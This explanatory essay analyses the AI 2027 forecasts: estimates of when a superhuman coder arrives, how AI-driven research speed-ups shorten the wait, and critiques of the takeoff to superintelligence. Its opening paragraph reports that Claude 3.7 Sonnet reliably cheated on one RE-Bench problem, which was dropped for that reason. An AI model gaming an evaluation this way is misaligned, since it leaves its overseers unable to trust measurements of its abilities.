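The benchmarks-and-gaps method starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of realistic problems in AI research engineering, such as making a piece of low-level code run faster. Each problem has a numerical score, so an AI can try many solutions and keep the best. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because models could do well by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

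The median human score was 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6. Lifland and Jurkovic considered the benchmark saturated at 1.5. That score would beat about 95% of human attempts, and they thought the best human would average roughly that in eight hours.

To estimate when this would happen, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores over time. They couldn't tell from the data where the curve would level off, so they assumed a maximum of about 2.0. The fitted curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Instead of this curve, the simulation uses date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic and from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and FutureSearch. Lifland told titotal that the curve had informed these ranges.

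An AI that saturates RE-Bench still isn't an SC. RE-Bench problems need only a few hundred lines of code and come with clear goals and an automatic score, whereas engineers at an AI company work with huge codebases, vague requests and several connected projects at once. Lifland and Jurkovic divided the difference into seven gaps that an AI has to cross in order, each with a milestone harder than the last. The table shows how many months each gap would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress, with 80% ranges in brackets.

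| Gap | What the AI can do once it has crossed the gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long projects with clear instructions and tests, changing up to 10,000 lines of code | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) | METR's trend, with judged start and end points |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) | Rough data from METR's tasks |
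| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) | Some data, mostly judgment |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that affect one another | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) | Judgment |
| Specialization | Work on the AI company's actual projects | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) | Judgment |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, with 30 times as many copies as engineers | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) | Trends in AI prices |
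| Other | Anything else an SC needs | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) | Judgment |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 | |

The simulated totals tend to be higher than the sums in the last row, because a gap that closes very slowly can add years, while one that closes quickly can save only a few months. The gaps are also correlated in the simulation, so if one turns out to be hard to close, the others probably will too.

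### Which gaps rest on data

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had better data for the time-horizon and cost-and-speed gaps than for the other five. These two gaps make up 59% of Lifland's total and 67% of Jurkovic's, but only 35% of FutureSearch's. Even for these gaps, the forecasters had to make several guesses before they could use the data.

For the time-horizon gap, Lifland guessed that an AI which had just saturated RE-Bench would succeed on about 60% of eight-hour tasks. METR had found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% makes a model's time horizon five times shorter. Going from 60% to 80% might make it 3.5 times shorter, which gives a starting horizon of about 2.5 hours. The target is around 90 hours, so the AI needs about five more doublings. The forecasters expected each doubling to take about three months by then, or 15 months in total, close to the simulated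 medians of 18 and 16. The idea of a steady trend and the conversion between success rates came from METR, while the starting point, the target and the future doubling time were all judgments.

The estimates for cost and speed rest on more evidence. Epoch AI had found that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, with a median of 50. Progress on RE-Bench suggested a drop of up to 1,000-fold a year. From these figures, Lifland estimated that a 30-fold reduction would take between four months and a year and a half, then widened the range considerably. In December 2025 he added a correction saying he should have calculated how long it would take to get both the extra speed and the extra copies. That would have given him 0.7 years from the RE-Bench trend or 1.9 years from Epoch AI's, compared with his published median of just under 0.6 years.

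For engineering complexity, Lifland and Jurkovic noticed that METR's longer tasks also involve proportionally more code. They treated the jump to a much larger codebase as two more doublings, or about six months, then halved the estimate because the AI would be improving at only one thing. The calculation assumes a trend measured on small programs continues to programs of half a million lines.

The feedback-loop estimates rest on little data. Lifland first estimated that an AI unable to try many solutions on RE-Bench and keep the best would be set back by 1 to 18 months of progress. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because many real tasks are much harder to evaluate than those in RE-Bench, then reduced the result by 50–90% because an AI that could complete massive coding projects would already have learned to cope with poor feedback. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges,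 and used its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed about right to him.

For parallel projects and specialization, the forecasters argued mainly that an AI that had got this far would already have most of the skills it needed. The last gap allows for problems they had not thought of. Dividing the work into gaps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't provide evidence about the gaps nobody had measured.

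### AI speeds up its own development

Both methods calculate the remaining progress in months at the 2024 pace. The actual wait is shorter because AI speeds up the research. Jurkovic estimated that chatbots and coding assistants were already making algorithms improve 3–30% faster, and Lifland roughly agreed. In the time-horizon method, the progress multiplier therefore starts at about 1.1. It rises to 8.5 in Lifland's forecast and 5.5 in Jurkovic's by the time the SC arrives. They took these final values partly from the takeoff forecast, so their dates for the SC depend to some extent on the forecast of what happens after it.

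In the published code, Lifland's multiplier is about 3.1 when the AI is halfway to becoming an SC. The multiplier speeds up only algorithms, not computing power, so overall progress is the average of 3.1 and 1, or about twice the 2024 pace. When the SC arrives, the multiplier is 8.5 and overall progress is 4.75 times the 2024 pace.

The program works through this one day at a time. At the start, each day brings slightly more than one day's worth of 2024 progress. That progress raises the multiplier a little, which makes the next day slightly more productive. With the inputs at their central values, Lifland's wait shrinks to about 52% of what it would otherwise be and Jurkovic's to about 60%. Applying this to the time-horizon method gives these dates, counting from March 2025:

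| | Before speed-ups (including 4 months for cost and speed) | After speed-ups | Arrival, allowing for unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, exponential | 77 months | 40 months | mid-2028 |
| Lifland, superexponential | 41 months | 21 months | late 2026 |
| Jurkovic, exponential | 49 months | 29 months | mid-2027 |
| Jurkovic, superexponential | 33 months | 20 months | late 2026 |

In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. None of the four paths reaches it by then without speed-ups. When speed-ups are included, both superexponential paths do, and Jurkovic's exponential path misses the date by only a few months.

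The speed-ups matter just as much in the benchmarks-and-gaps method. There the multiplier starts when AI saturates RE-Bench. Algorithms are then improving 5–60% faster than in 2024, and the multiplier rises from there to the same final values. When titotal ran Lifland's version without speed-ups, the median date was about four years later.

Part of this effect came from a coding error that made the multiplier rise too early, which brought the median forward by about nine months. Lifland also told AXRP that the model had neglected diminishing returns to research, which gets harder as people use up the easy improvements. Its replacement, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts full coding automation about three to five years later, in large part because its speed-ups are weaker.

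Lifland and Jurkovic did include some slowdowns in their forecast. If the SC hasn't arrived by about 2028, the number of human researchers starts to grow more slowly, and from 2029 computing power grows half as fast because companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate. These slowdowns don't affect the chance of an SC in 2027. They mainly push the late dates later, which widens the forecast's range.

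### The results in April 2025

The forecasters also gave an all-things-considered forecast, in which they adjusted the models' dates for things like geopolitics and the economy. The table gives all the April medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method | August 2027 (October 2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (December 2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
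| All things considered | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Every median is later than the scenario's March 2027. The closest exact date is Lifland's August 2027 from the time-horizon method, which gave about a 55% chance of an SC by the end of that year, according to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. But Lifland trusted this method less than benchmarks and gaps, which gave a median 16 months later, and his final judgment was later still. (He revised both models in May 2025, and the dates moved back again.)

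Both methods use METR's time horizons, the same probabilities for the shape of growth and the same final multipliers. If horizons grow more slowly than the forecasters expected, or AI turns out to be less useful for research, both methods give later dates. Jurkovic's medians from the two methods both fall in 2027, but their agreement is weak support for that year because the methods share so many assumptions.

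The shape of growth matters much less in the benchmarks-and-gaps method, because it affects only the five or so doublings between RE-Bench and the time-horizon milestone. The remaining gaps are fixed amounts of progress. Someone who rejects superexponential growth could still get an early date from this method by accepting Lifland's estimates of the gaps and the speed-ups. Someone who thinks the gaps are much larger, as FutureSearch did, would get a late one.

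### Why FutureSearch expected a later date

Dan Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, explained the group's view in *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*. They liked the benchmarks-and-gaps method, roughly agreed with the other forecasters about when AI would saturate RE-Bench, and gave a slightly shorter estimate for the time-horizon gap. They disagreed with the others about how far an AI that did well on RE-Bench would still be from doing an engineer's job. Schwarz compared the group's estimates with the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's and found four large differences.

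The largest difference was for feedback loops, where FutureSearch expected 18.3 months and the others an average of 4.5. AI companies train their models on tasks where a person or a program can check the answer. If a software project takes a human six months, producing examples of it or checking the AI's work could also take about six months, which would limit how fast a company could train an AI to do it. FutureSearch also pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores between 25 and 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and that much of the agents' success came from adjusting the initial settings until the score improved. An AI that works this way would struggle with a task that has no score.

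Lifland shared some of this concern. He wrote that progress on tasks with easily checked answers had repeatedly surprised him, but that the effect on real work had been smaller than he would have expected. Jurkovic looked for evidence by comparing tidy and messier tasks in METR's data. AI performance on the messier tasks was about 15 months behind for tasks under an hour long and about 7 months behind for longer ones.

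Jurkovic first estimated from RE-Bench that crossing the whole feedback gap would take 12 to 24 months, a range centered near FutureSearch's estimate of 18.3 months. But Jurkovic expected an AI that could already do very long projects to have crossed about half of the gap, and thought that training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to vaguer ones. Jurkovic's final estimate was three months. Halving the original range gives 6 to 12 months, so the rest of the reduction came from optimism about training. FutureSearch was more doubtful that skill at long tasks would close the gap. Nobody could settle this in April 2025, because no AI could yet do month-long projects, whether or not the results were easy to check.

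For engineering complexity, FutureSearch estimated 11 months instead of 3. They thought changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 was a different kind of work from writing a small program. An AI might have to understand a million lines, and fixing a bug could mean modifying more than 10,000 of them. If companies needed to create artificial training examples of such large changes, that could also take a long time.

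They estimated 13.5 months for cost and speed, about seven months more than the others. They expected the price of AI output to fall about 10-fold a year, rather than the 50-fold Epoch AI had measured. This part of the disagreement is the easiest to settle with later data, since anyone can look up what AI companies charge.

The remaining difference, about ten months, came from the allowance for unforeseen problems. FutureSearch's leading candidate for such a problem was communication between AI agents. An SC doesn't have to decide what research the company should do, but even a request to make some code run faster involves choosing an approach, dividing the work among many agents and combining the results. Neither RE-Bench nor METR's time horizons test whether thousands of copies can do this.

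These four differences add up to about 39 months at the 2024 pace of progress. They account for nearly all of the disagreement between FutureSearch and the other forecasters, and most of them concern gaps for which there was little or no data. METR's trend is therefore of limited help in choosing between 2028 and 2032. It matters more whether skills an AI learns on well-defined tasks will carry over to disorderly work at a real company.

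FutureSearch's final median was November 2033, almost two years later than their model's January 2032, although Schwarz described the adjustment as about one year. They thought governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, or a leading company might stumble, for instance by losing a lawsuit over its corporate structure. They also doubted that the companies would make superhuman coding their top priority, as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

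## The takeoff forecast: from superhuman coder to superintelligence in a year

Kokotajlo and Lifland's takeoff forecast begins where the timelines forecast ends, with a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027. Its three stages go from the SC to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), then to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and then to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

The forecast uses two numbers for each stage, a progress multiplier and a human-only time. The human-only time is how long the company's staff would take to get from one milestone to the next if they couldn't use their AIs for research, hired nobody and got no more chips. The median human-only times add up to 118 years. The forecast shortens this to about one year because the multiplier rises from 5 to 2,000 along the way.

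### How the two numbers combine

The simplest calculation divides the years of human work in a stage by the speed multiplier. As Lifland explained to AXRP, three years of human work at 5 times the speed takes three-fifths of a year. But the AI also improves during each stage, so the simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from its starting value to its final one. In the first stage, for example, the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, and is about 11 when half the work is done.

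If H is the human-only time, a is the multiplier at the start of the stage and b is the multiplier at the end, the calendar time is:

time = (H ÷ a) × (1 − a/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

The first bracket is the time the stage would take if the AI never improved, and the rest of the formula shortens it. From SC to SAR, the first bracket is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8 years. Multiplying by the rest of the formula, about 0.5, gives 0.4 years. The table compares the formula with the simulation's published results, with 80% ranges in brackets.

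| Stage | Human-only time | Multiplier | Formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The small difference in the first row comes from the 15% chance that the stage takes no time, which lowers the overall median human-only time to about 3.4 years. The formula gives 0.34 for that median.

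The three results add up to a little over ten months. The simulation's median for the whole takeoff is higher, at 13 months, because the possible delays are much longer than the possible savings, as in the timelines forecast. If the multiplier stayed at its starting value throughout each stage, the total would be nearly two years.

This division is valid only if the human-only times already account for diminishing returns, as they are meant to. The multiplier compares AIs and humans working on the same problem at the same point, however hard it has become. The timelines model used a similar shortcut without accounting for diminishing returns, which Lifland later called a mistake.

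### A century of human research

In the first stage, an AI that can already write any code acquires research taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland considered four ways this could happen. They gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, since people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines. They gave a 25% chance that the company needs only new training exercises, such as predicting an experiment's result before it runs, which its staff could build in about two years.

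They put 30% on the exercises needing much more computing power than the SC's training did. In that case, the staff would first have to make the algorithms more efficient, which might take five years. They put the last 30% on an unsolved scientific problem, such as getting an AI to learn from far less data, and they guessed that solving it would also take five years. They ruled out decades because researchers in game-playing AI had overcome many such barriers in about ten years.

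For the second stage, from the SAR to the SIAR, the takeoff forecast assumes that each doubling of the total research ever done on AI improves an AI's value as a researcher by the same factor. It also assumes that the total will be about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 rate, when AI matches the company's median researcher. Humans would need another 5 years to reach the SAR, which raises the total from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. The jump from the SAR to the SIAR is by definition twice as big as the jump from the median researcher to the SAR, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34 years, an increase of about 19.

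The result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate, which was a guess. If humans needed 1 year to get from the median researcher to the SAR, the second stage would take 2.3 years. If they needed 25, it would take almost 400 years. The forecast's enormous range for this stage comes mostly from applying the rule to this one uncertain number.

The third stage uses the same rule. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that surpassing a whole profession, rather than one company's staff, would take slightly less than another jump of the same size, and that extending this ability from AI research to every other cognitive task would take about half a jump. They raised the total to 1.5 jumps, or roughly 80 years at the central values and 95 in the simulation. They thought the top of the range, a million years, was probably too high.

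A reader on the forum LessWrong thought the half jump needed much more justification, given how much depends on it. Lifland replied in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* (2025) that an AI able to run long research projects would have general skills that carry over to other work, and that an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up whatever else a field requires. He agreed that the supplement hadn't justified the step thoroughly, and said the authors hadn't got around to it.

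Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can say how much losing their chips would slow their work, but nobody has improved a superhuman machine without its help.

### Where the multipliers come from

A superhuman coder makes coding perhaps 100 times faster, but Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that it makes AI research overall only 5 times faster, since experiments still take time and people still have to choose them. The gain comes from using chips better. When coding takes almost no effort, a company can use all its chips for its most important project for a while, run smaller experiments, catch bugs before they ruin a run and test more things at once. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed a range for each of these effects, included a reduction because identical AIs share blind spots,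 and multiplied everything together to get 5.8.

The same approach gave a multiplier of 417 for the SAR, with a 90% range of 130 to 1,900. This felt too high to the authors, who preferred two estimates based more on surveys, 26 and 24. There was also some evidence that multiplying many separate effects inflates the result. An earlier report had asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies how much faster progress would be with 30 AI copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5x, but their estimates for the individual effects multiplied to about 14x. The authors acknowledged that this is a reason to doubt the SC's multiplier as well.

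The estimate of 26 starts with a company whose human researchers simply work faster, then changes one thing at a time until the researchers are SARs.

| Step | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every researcher works 30 times faster, with the same chips | 7 | Poll of six AI safety researchers, adjusted |
| There are 30 times as many of them | 3 | Judgment |
| All are as good as the company's best | 2.5 | Survey of eight researchers |
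| They are less varied than people | about 0.5 | Guess |
| Total | 26 | |

The first factor depends on how much a shortage of chips would slow researchers down. Someone who works 30 times faster has a thirtieth as much computing power for each hour of thought. The median answer from the six researchers polled was 60% of normal speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40%, because work at leading AI companies uses more computing power than most safety research. They then extended the estimate to a thirtieth of the computing power and got 22%, so researchers working 30 times faster would make progress at 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times the normal rate. (Their formula actually gives 26%, which makes the factor nearly 8.) Without the adjustment from 60% to 40%, the factor would be about 14. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked only about having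 more computing power, so it didn't help with this question.

For the third factor, the authors asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. A real company already has some top researchers, so the authors took the square root, 2.5.

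The other estimate, 24, comes from doubling the five employees' 5x and multiplying by the same 2.5. The doubling is there because their question covered all AI progress, and only about half of that comes from software. The two estimates are close, but both depend on the 2.5, which came from eight people.

The eight also supplied the later multipliers. They thought research taste alone made a company of the best researchers 3.25 times as fast as one of median researchers. The SIAR is two such gaps above the SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so its multiplier is 10 times the SAR's, or 250. For the ASI, the authors lowered the result of a similar calculation to a factor of 8, which gives 2,000. They assumed that better taste keeps speeding up research well beyond the level of the best human. They argued that the differences among people don't shrink near the top, so the best living researcher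 is unlikely to be close to the limit.

The simulation includes no uncertainty in any of the four multipliers, but the authors' 90% range for the first survey-based estimate of the SAR's multiplier was 8 to 139. If the later multipliers rise and fall with it, the formula gives a takeoff of just over two years at the low end of that range and about four months at the high end.

Forecasters from FutureSearch also expected the middle stage to be slower. Conditional on a SAR in 2027, their median time from SAR to SIAR was one year. They thought humans alone would need only 11.5 years, fewer than the authors' 19, but their numbers imply that AI would speed up the work by an average factor of roughly 12, compared with about 60 for the authors.

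### Diminishing returns

Whether a takeoff speeds up or slows down depends on a quantity called r. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the value of an AI's research labour doubles r times. If r is 1, the AIs work twice as fast after each doubling, but the next doubling needs twice as much research, so it takes as long as the last. If r is 2, they work four times as fast and the next doubling takes half as long. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

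Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated indirectly that r is about 4. Going from 10 to 15 years of research, or 0.6 doublings, turns the median researcher into a SAR, which they took to be worth a fivefold speed-up, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.6 gives about 4. If this step took humans 10 years instead of 5, r would be 2.3.

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds influenced the supplement, had a best guess of 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. The table shows how different values affect the stage from SAR to SIAR under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, if the multiplier still goes from 25 to 250.

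| r | Human-only time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| 2.3 | 60 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 | 89 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.2 | 520 years | 8 years |

Davidson thought there was a 50% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, three years of normal progress would fit into one. The last row isn't his forecast, but it shows that the supplement's one-year takeoff needs an r well above 1, the threshold for acceleration.

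The disagreement is mainly about what counts as progress. Davidson looked at efficiency, such as how much less computing power a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this missed the value of new abilities. A 2015 algorithm might need an astronomical amount of computing power to match a 2025 model, or might never match it. They compared this to chess, where even billions of years of study wouldn't make Magnus Carlsen as good as the best computer programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for new abilities, but they thought he should have raised it more. They may be right, but they had no measurement of how much more.

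*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the two kinds of progress separate parameters. In its model, better technology gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. This should make the disagreement easier to study, but the model doesn't account for shortages of chips for training and experiments.

Better estimates of r have also appeared. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill on the history of three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The evidence is weak, since two of the three 90% ranges extend below 1, one as low as 0.38. The paper's coauthors include Davidson, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

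Using the average of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculated that after full automation each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. Starting from the current pace of one doubling every 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The supplement's median time from SAR to ASI is shorter, at nine months, but its calculation starts from a faster pace. It assumes that when the SAR arrives, software is already improving 25 times faster than humans could manage.

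The historical estimates of r could be too high or too low. Computing power grew quickly during the same years, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from larger training runs, in which case r would be lower when the number of chips is fixed. The estimates could also be too low, because most ignore improvements made after a model's initial training. They also don't capture the possibility that one brilliant researcher finds what a thousand mediocre ones would miss, which is close to Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument for a high r.

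The authors' later model replaces r with two parameters. Lifland told AXRP that M is how much research taste improves when software becomes ten times as efficient, and beta is how much more research the next tenfold gain requires. Software progress accelerates if M is greater than beta. The model sets beta from the history of AI since about 2012, which improves on the supplement's guesses. The estimate of M still relies partly on surveys about how much better the best researchers are than the median, and Lifland said that almost nobody had publicly studied how fast AI's research taste improves.

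### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a principle from computer engineering, limits how much a process can speed up when part of it doesn't. If 10% of AI research takes as long as before, the whole can't go more than ten times faster, however fast the other 90% becomes.

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated this objection and replied that research isn't a fixed list of tasks, because an AI that chooses better experiments needs fewer of them. Suppose writing the code for experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If the AI picks experiments that are each as useful as three of the old ones, progress still triples.

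Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, wasn't convinced. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025), he pointed out that building AI also involves collecting and cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety. Good taste in experiments doesn't make up for slowness in all of these. Someone in the discussion that followed gave an example with 200 activities, in which AI is little help with ten minor ones that make up 1% of the work. Those ten would limit the speedup to 100 times, which is less than the forecast's last two multipliers.

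In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered that the milestone definitions already deal with this. A SAR must outperform the best humans at every part of AI research, including any part that would otherwise hold the rest back, so if AI is still poor at ten activities, the company doesn't yet have a SAR.

Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection in its original form. But the definition that supports the multiplier also makes the milestone harder to reach. Greenblatt thought a SAR would probably have to match or beat the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman said this might increase his estimate of the time needed to reach it, and Greenblatt suggested the real disagreement was about the human-only times. Accepting the multiplier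 of 25 on these grounds therefore raises the question of whether four years of human work is enough to get from a superhuman coder to an AI that good.

Newman also remained skeptical of the largest multipliers. In Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* (2025), he worked out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might require. AIs would have to choose experiments that were 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. He also doubted the SC's multiplier. Research needs chips and data as well as engineers, so automating 80% of engineers' work would fall far short of a fivefold speed-up.

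### Whether better researchers can make up for a shortage of chips

Greenblatt agreed that chips could be a serious bottleneck, and thought the important question was to what extent better researchers could work around it. He guessed that the best employee of an AI company gets about ten times as much out of a given amount of computing power as the median employee. If this pattern continued, an AI two such gaps above the best employee would get 100 times as much out of it as that employee. He saw no sign of the gains slowing down within the human range and considered the extrapolation reasonable.

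The opposing view is that progress in algorithms depends mostly on having enough chips to test ideas. The economic modellers Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for experiments and data, and that even if it starts higher it will soon fall. In that case, automating research would make software less than ten times as efficient before progress slowed. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that r would probably stay well above 1. They cited their survey, in which better researchers made a large difference on the same chips, and the very high salaries AI companies pay their top people. Both suggest that talent matters a lot when hundreds of people share a company's chips, but they are weaker evidence about hundreds of thousands of automated researchers competing for the same chips.

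Labour would be plentiful. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's existing chips could do the work of between 2 million and 200 million researchers, if AI reached expert level and cost no more to run than it does now. The value of this labour depends on how easily it can substitute for computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is high, a company can make up for a shortage of chips with more labour, but if it is near zero, extra researchers add little without extra chips.

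Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on AI companies, using two models that gave opposite results. In their baseline model, labour was a good substitute for computing power, so a software-driven takeoff was plausible. In the other, which took into account that experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs, the elasticity was about zero, so more research labour alone might not be enough to cause one. They had little data, especially on wages and research computing.

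Which of the two answers is right depends on whether a researcher can learn what works in a huge model by testing small ones. Companies already extrapolate from small training runs, and a SAR might do it much better, but some ideas only help at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody has enough data to settle this. The companies have relevant records, including how they split spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

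*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how shortages of human labour, training data, or chips for training and running AIs could also weaken the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues point out that training also takes time. A large run currently takes three months or more, whereas the supplement's median for the whole stage from SAR to SIAR is under four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided most of this problem by having the company keep improving an existing model instead of retraining from scratch. Chan and colleagues consider that a possible workaround but don't know how far it can go.

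They concluded that the evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion, and that AI's contribution to research hadn't yet reached the level needed to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close. This supports the supplement's basic mechanism much more than the speed it forecasts. The AI 2027 team lowered its probability of very fast takeoffs in its 2026 forecasts.

### Where the takeoff and compute forecasts don't match

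In the takeoff simulation, the company gets no new chips after March 2027, although it keeps getting them in the story. In Dean's compute forecast, the chips available for experiments increase from about 1 million H100-equivalents in early 2027 to more than 5 million late in the year.

Leaving out growth in computing power makes the takeoff forecast too slow for the story it accompanies. If research speed depends on computing power as the poll-based estimate of the SAR's multiplier assumes, five times as many chips for experiments would roughly double the speed of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the omission as a limitation they hadn't had time to fix. The extra chips would help most if the compute bottleneck is severe, so critics who stress that bottleneck should also account for the extra chips.

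The multipliers also differ between the supplements. Dean's table has 4x, 10x, 50x and 2,000x for the four quarters of 2027, while the takeoff forecast has 5x, 25x, 250x and 2,000x at its four milestones. Some of the difference comes from timing, because his 10x falls between the SC and the SAR and his 50x falls between the SAR and the SIAR.

He labelled the multipliers as averages over each quarter, but the last one, 2,000, is much too high for that, because the story's company doesn't reach a SIAR until November or an ASI until December. The first three exactly match the story's values for March, June and September, so he probably copied the multiplier for the end of each quarter and mislabelled the row. The mistake doesn't affect his estimates of how many AI copies the company can run, because they don't use the multipliers directly.

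## How the scenario's dates were chosen, and why they follow the most likely path

Kokotajlo and Lifland state at the outset that the takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027 because that is when one arrives in the story. The story's date therefore can't have come from that forecast. It isn't the result of the timelines forecast either, whose medians are all later. The authors settled on 2027 more than a year before publication, when neither forecast existed in its published form.

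### The year came before the models

Kokotajlo's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as human experts at nearly all cognitive work, was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. He had held that view since December 2022, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by AI Futures Project. Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's overall timeline was similar to this median, though he thought Kokotajlo might have put superintelligence at around 2030.

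Lifland says Kokotajlo's reasons were mostly intuitive. AI systems in early 2024 already seemed very good at tasks that didn't require many steps. They were bad at noticing their own mistakes, breaking a problem into parts and giving up on an approach that wasn't working. AI companies had done little training in these skills, so Kokotajlo thought that increasing it by a few factors of ten might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark whose trend pointed to a perfect score later than 2027, or perhaps even 2026.

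The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because an AI that had mastered every benchmark would still face the gaps that the authors later tried to measure in the timelines forecast. METR's time-horizon trend is the best-known evidence for an early date, but it played no part in the original choice because METR published it only in March 2025. The authors had already picked 2027 when they used this trend, in a box in the story, to explain why a superhuman coder arrives early that year.

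The table shows the AGI medians of the two main forecasters while the team was writing.

| Date | Stage of the work | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First draft begins | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | Larsen joins | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | Early versions of the timelines model | 2028 (from February) | 2032 (from December) |
| April 2025 | Publication | 2028 | 2031 |

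The timelines model led Kokotajlo and Lifland to revise their forecasts in opposite directions. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that the benchmarks-and-gaps argument was the main reason he had moved his median a year later. Lifland had expected the model to give later dates than it did, so he moved his median earlier. The gap between their medians narrowed from eleven years to three.

The model led Kokotajlo to abandon 2027 as his median, which counts against the suspicion that the authors built it to justify a date they already wanted. This is weaker evidence about whether the model was right. The difference between 2027 and 2028 is tiny compared with how much both forecasters had changed their minds before the project began. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 (a rough reconstruction from another forecast he made) and 2030 by late 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

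### Locking in the story

AI 2027 describes how the team wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and continuing until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and did it again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. After finishing the race ending, they went back and wrote the slowdown branch from the same starting point.

The computing power forecast was the easiest of the three quantitative forecasts to fit into this process, because Dean had done much of it early and the team could adjust the numbers of chips without changing the plot. The other two came later, when changing their dates meant changing nearly everything else. Moving the coder to 2028 would have meant revising the sizes of the training runs and the numbers of AI copies, and also moving the theft of Agent-2 and the leak to the New York Times. Lifland told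 AXRP that a shift to 2028 or 2029, or a takeoff twice as fast or slow, would have been a lot of work, so the team made few changes. He described the timelines and takeoff supplements as mainly "an explanation of our reasoning".

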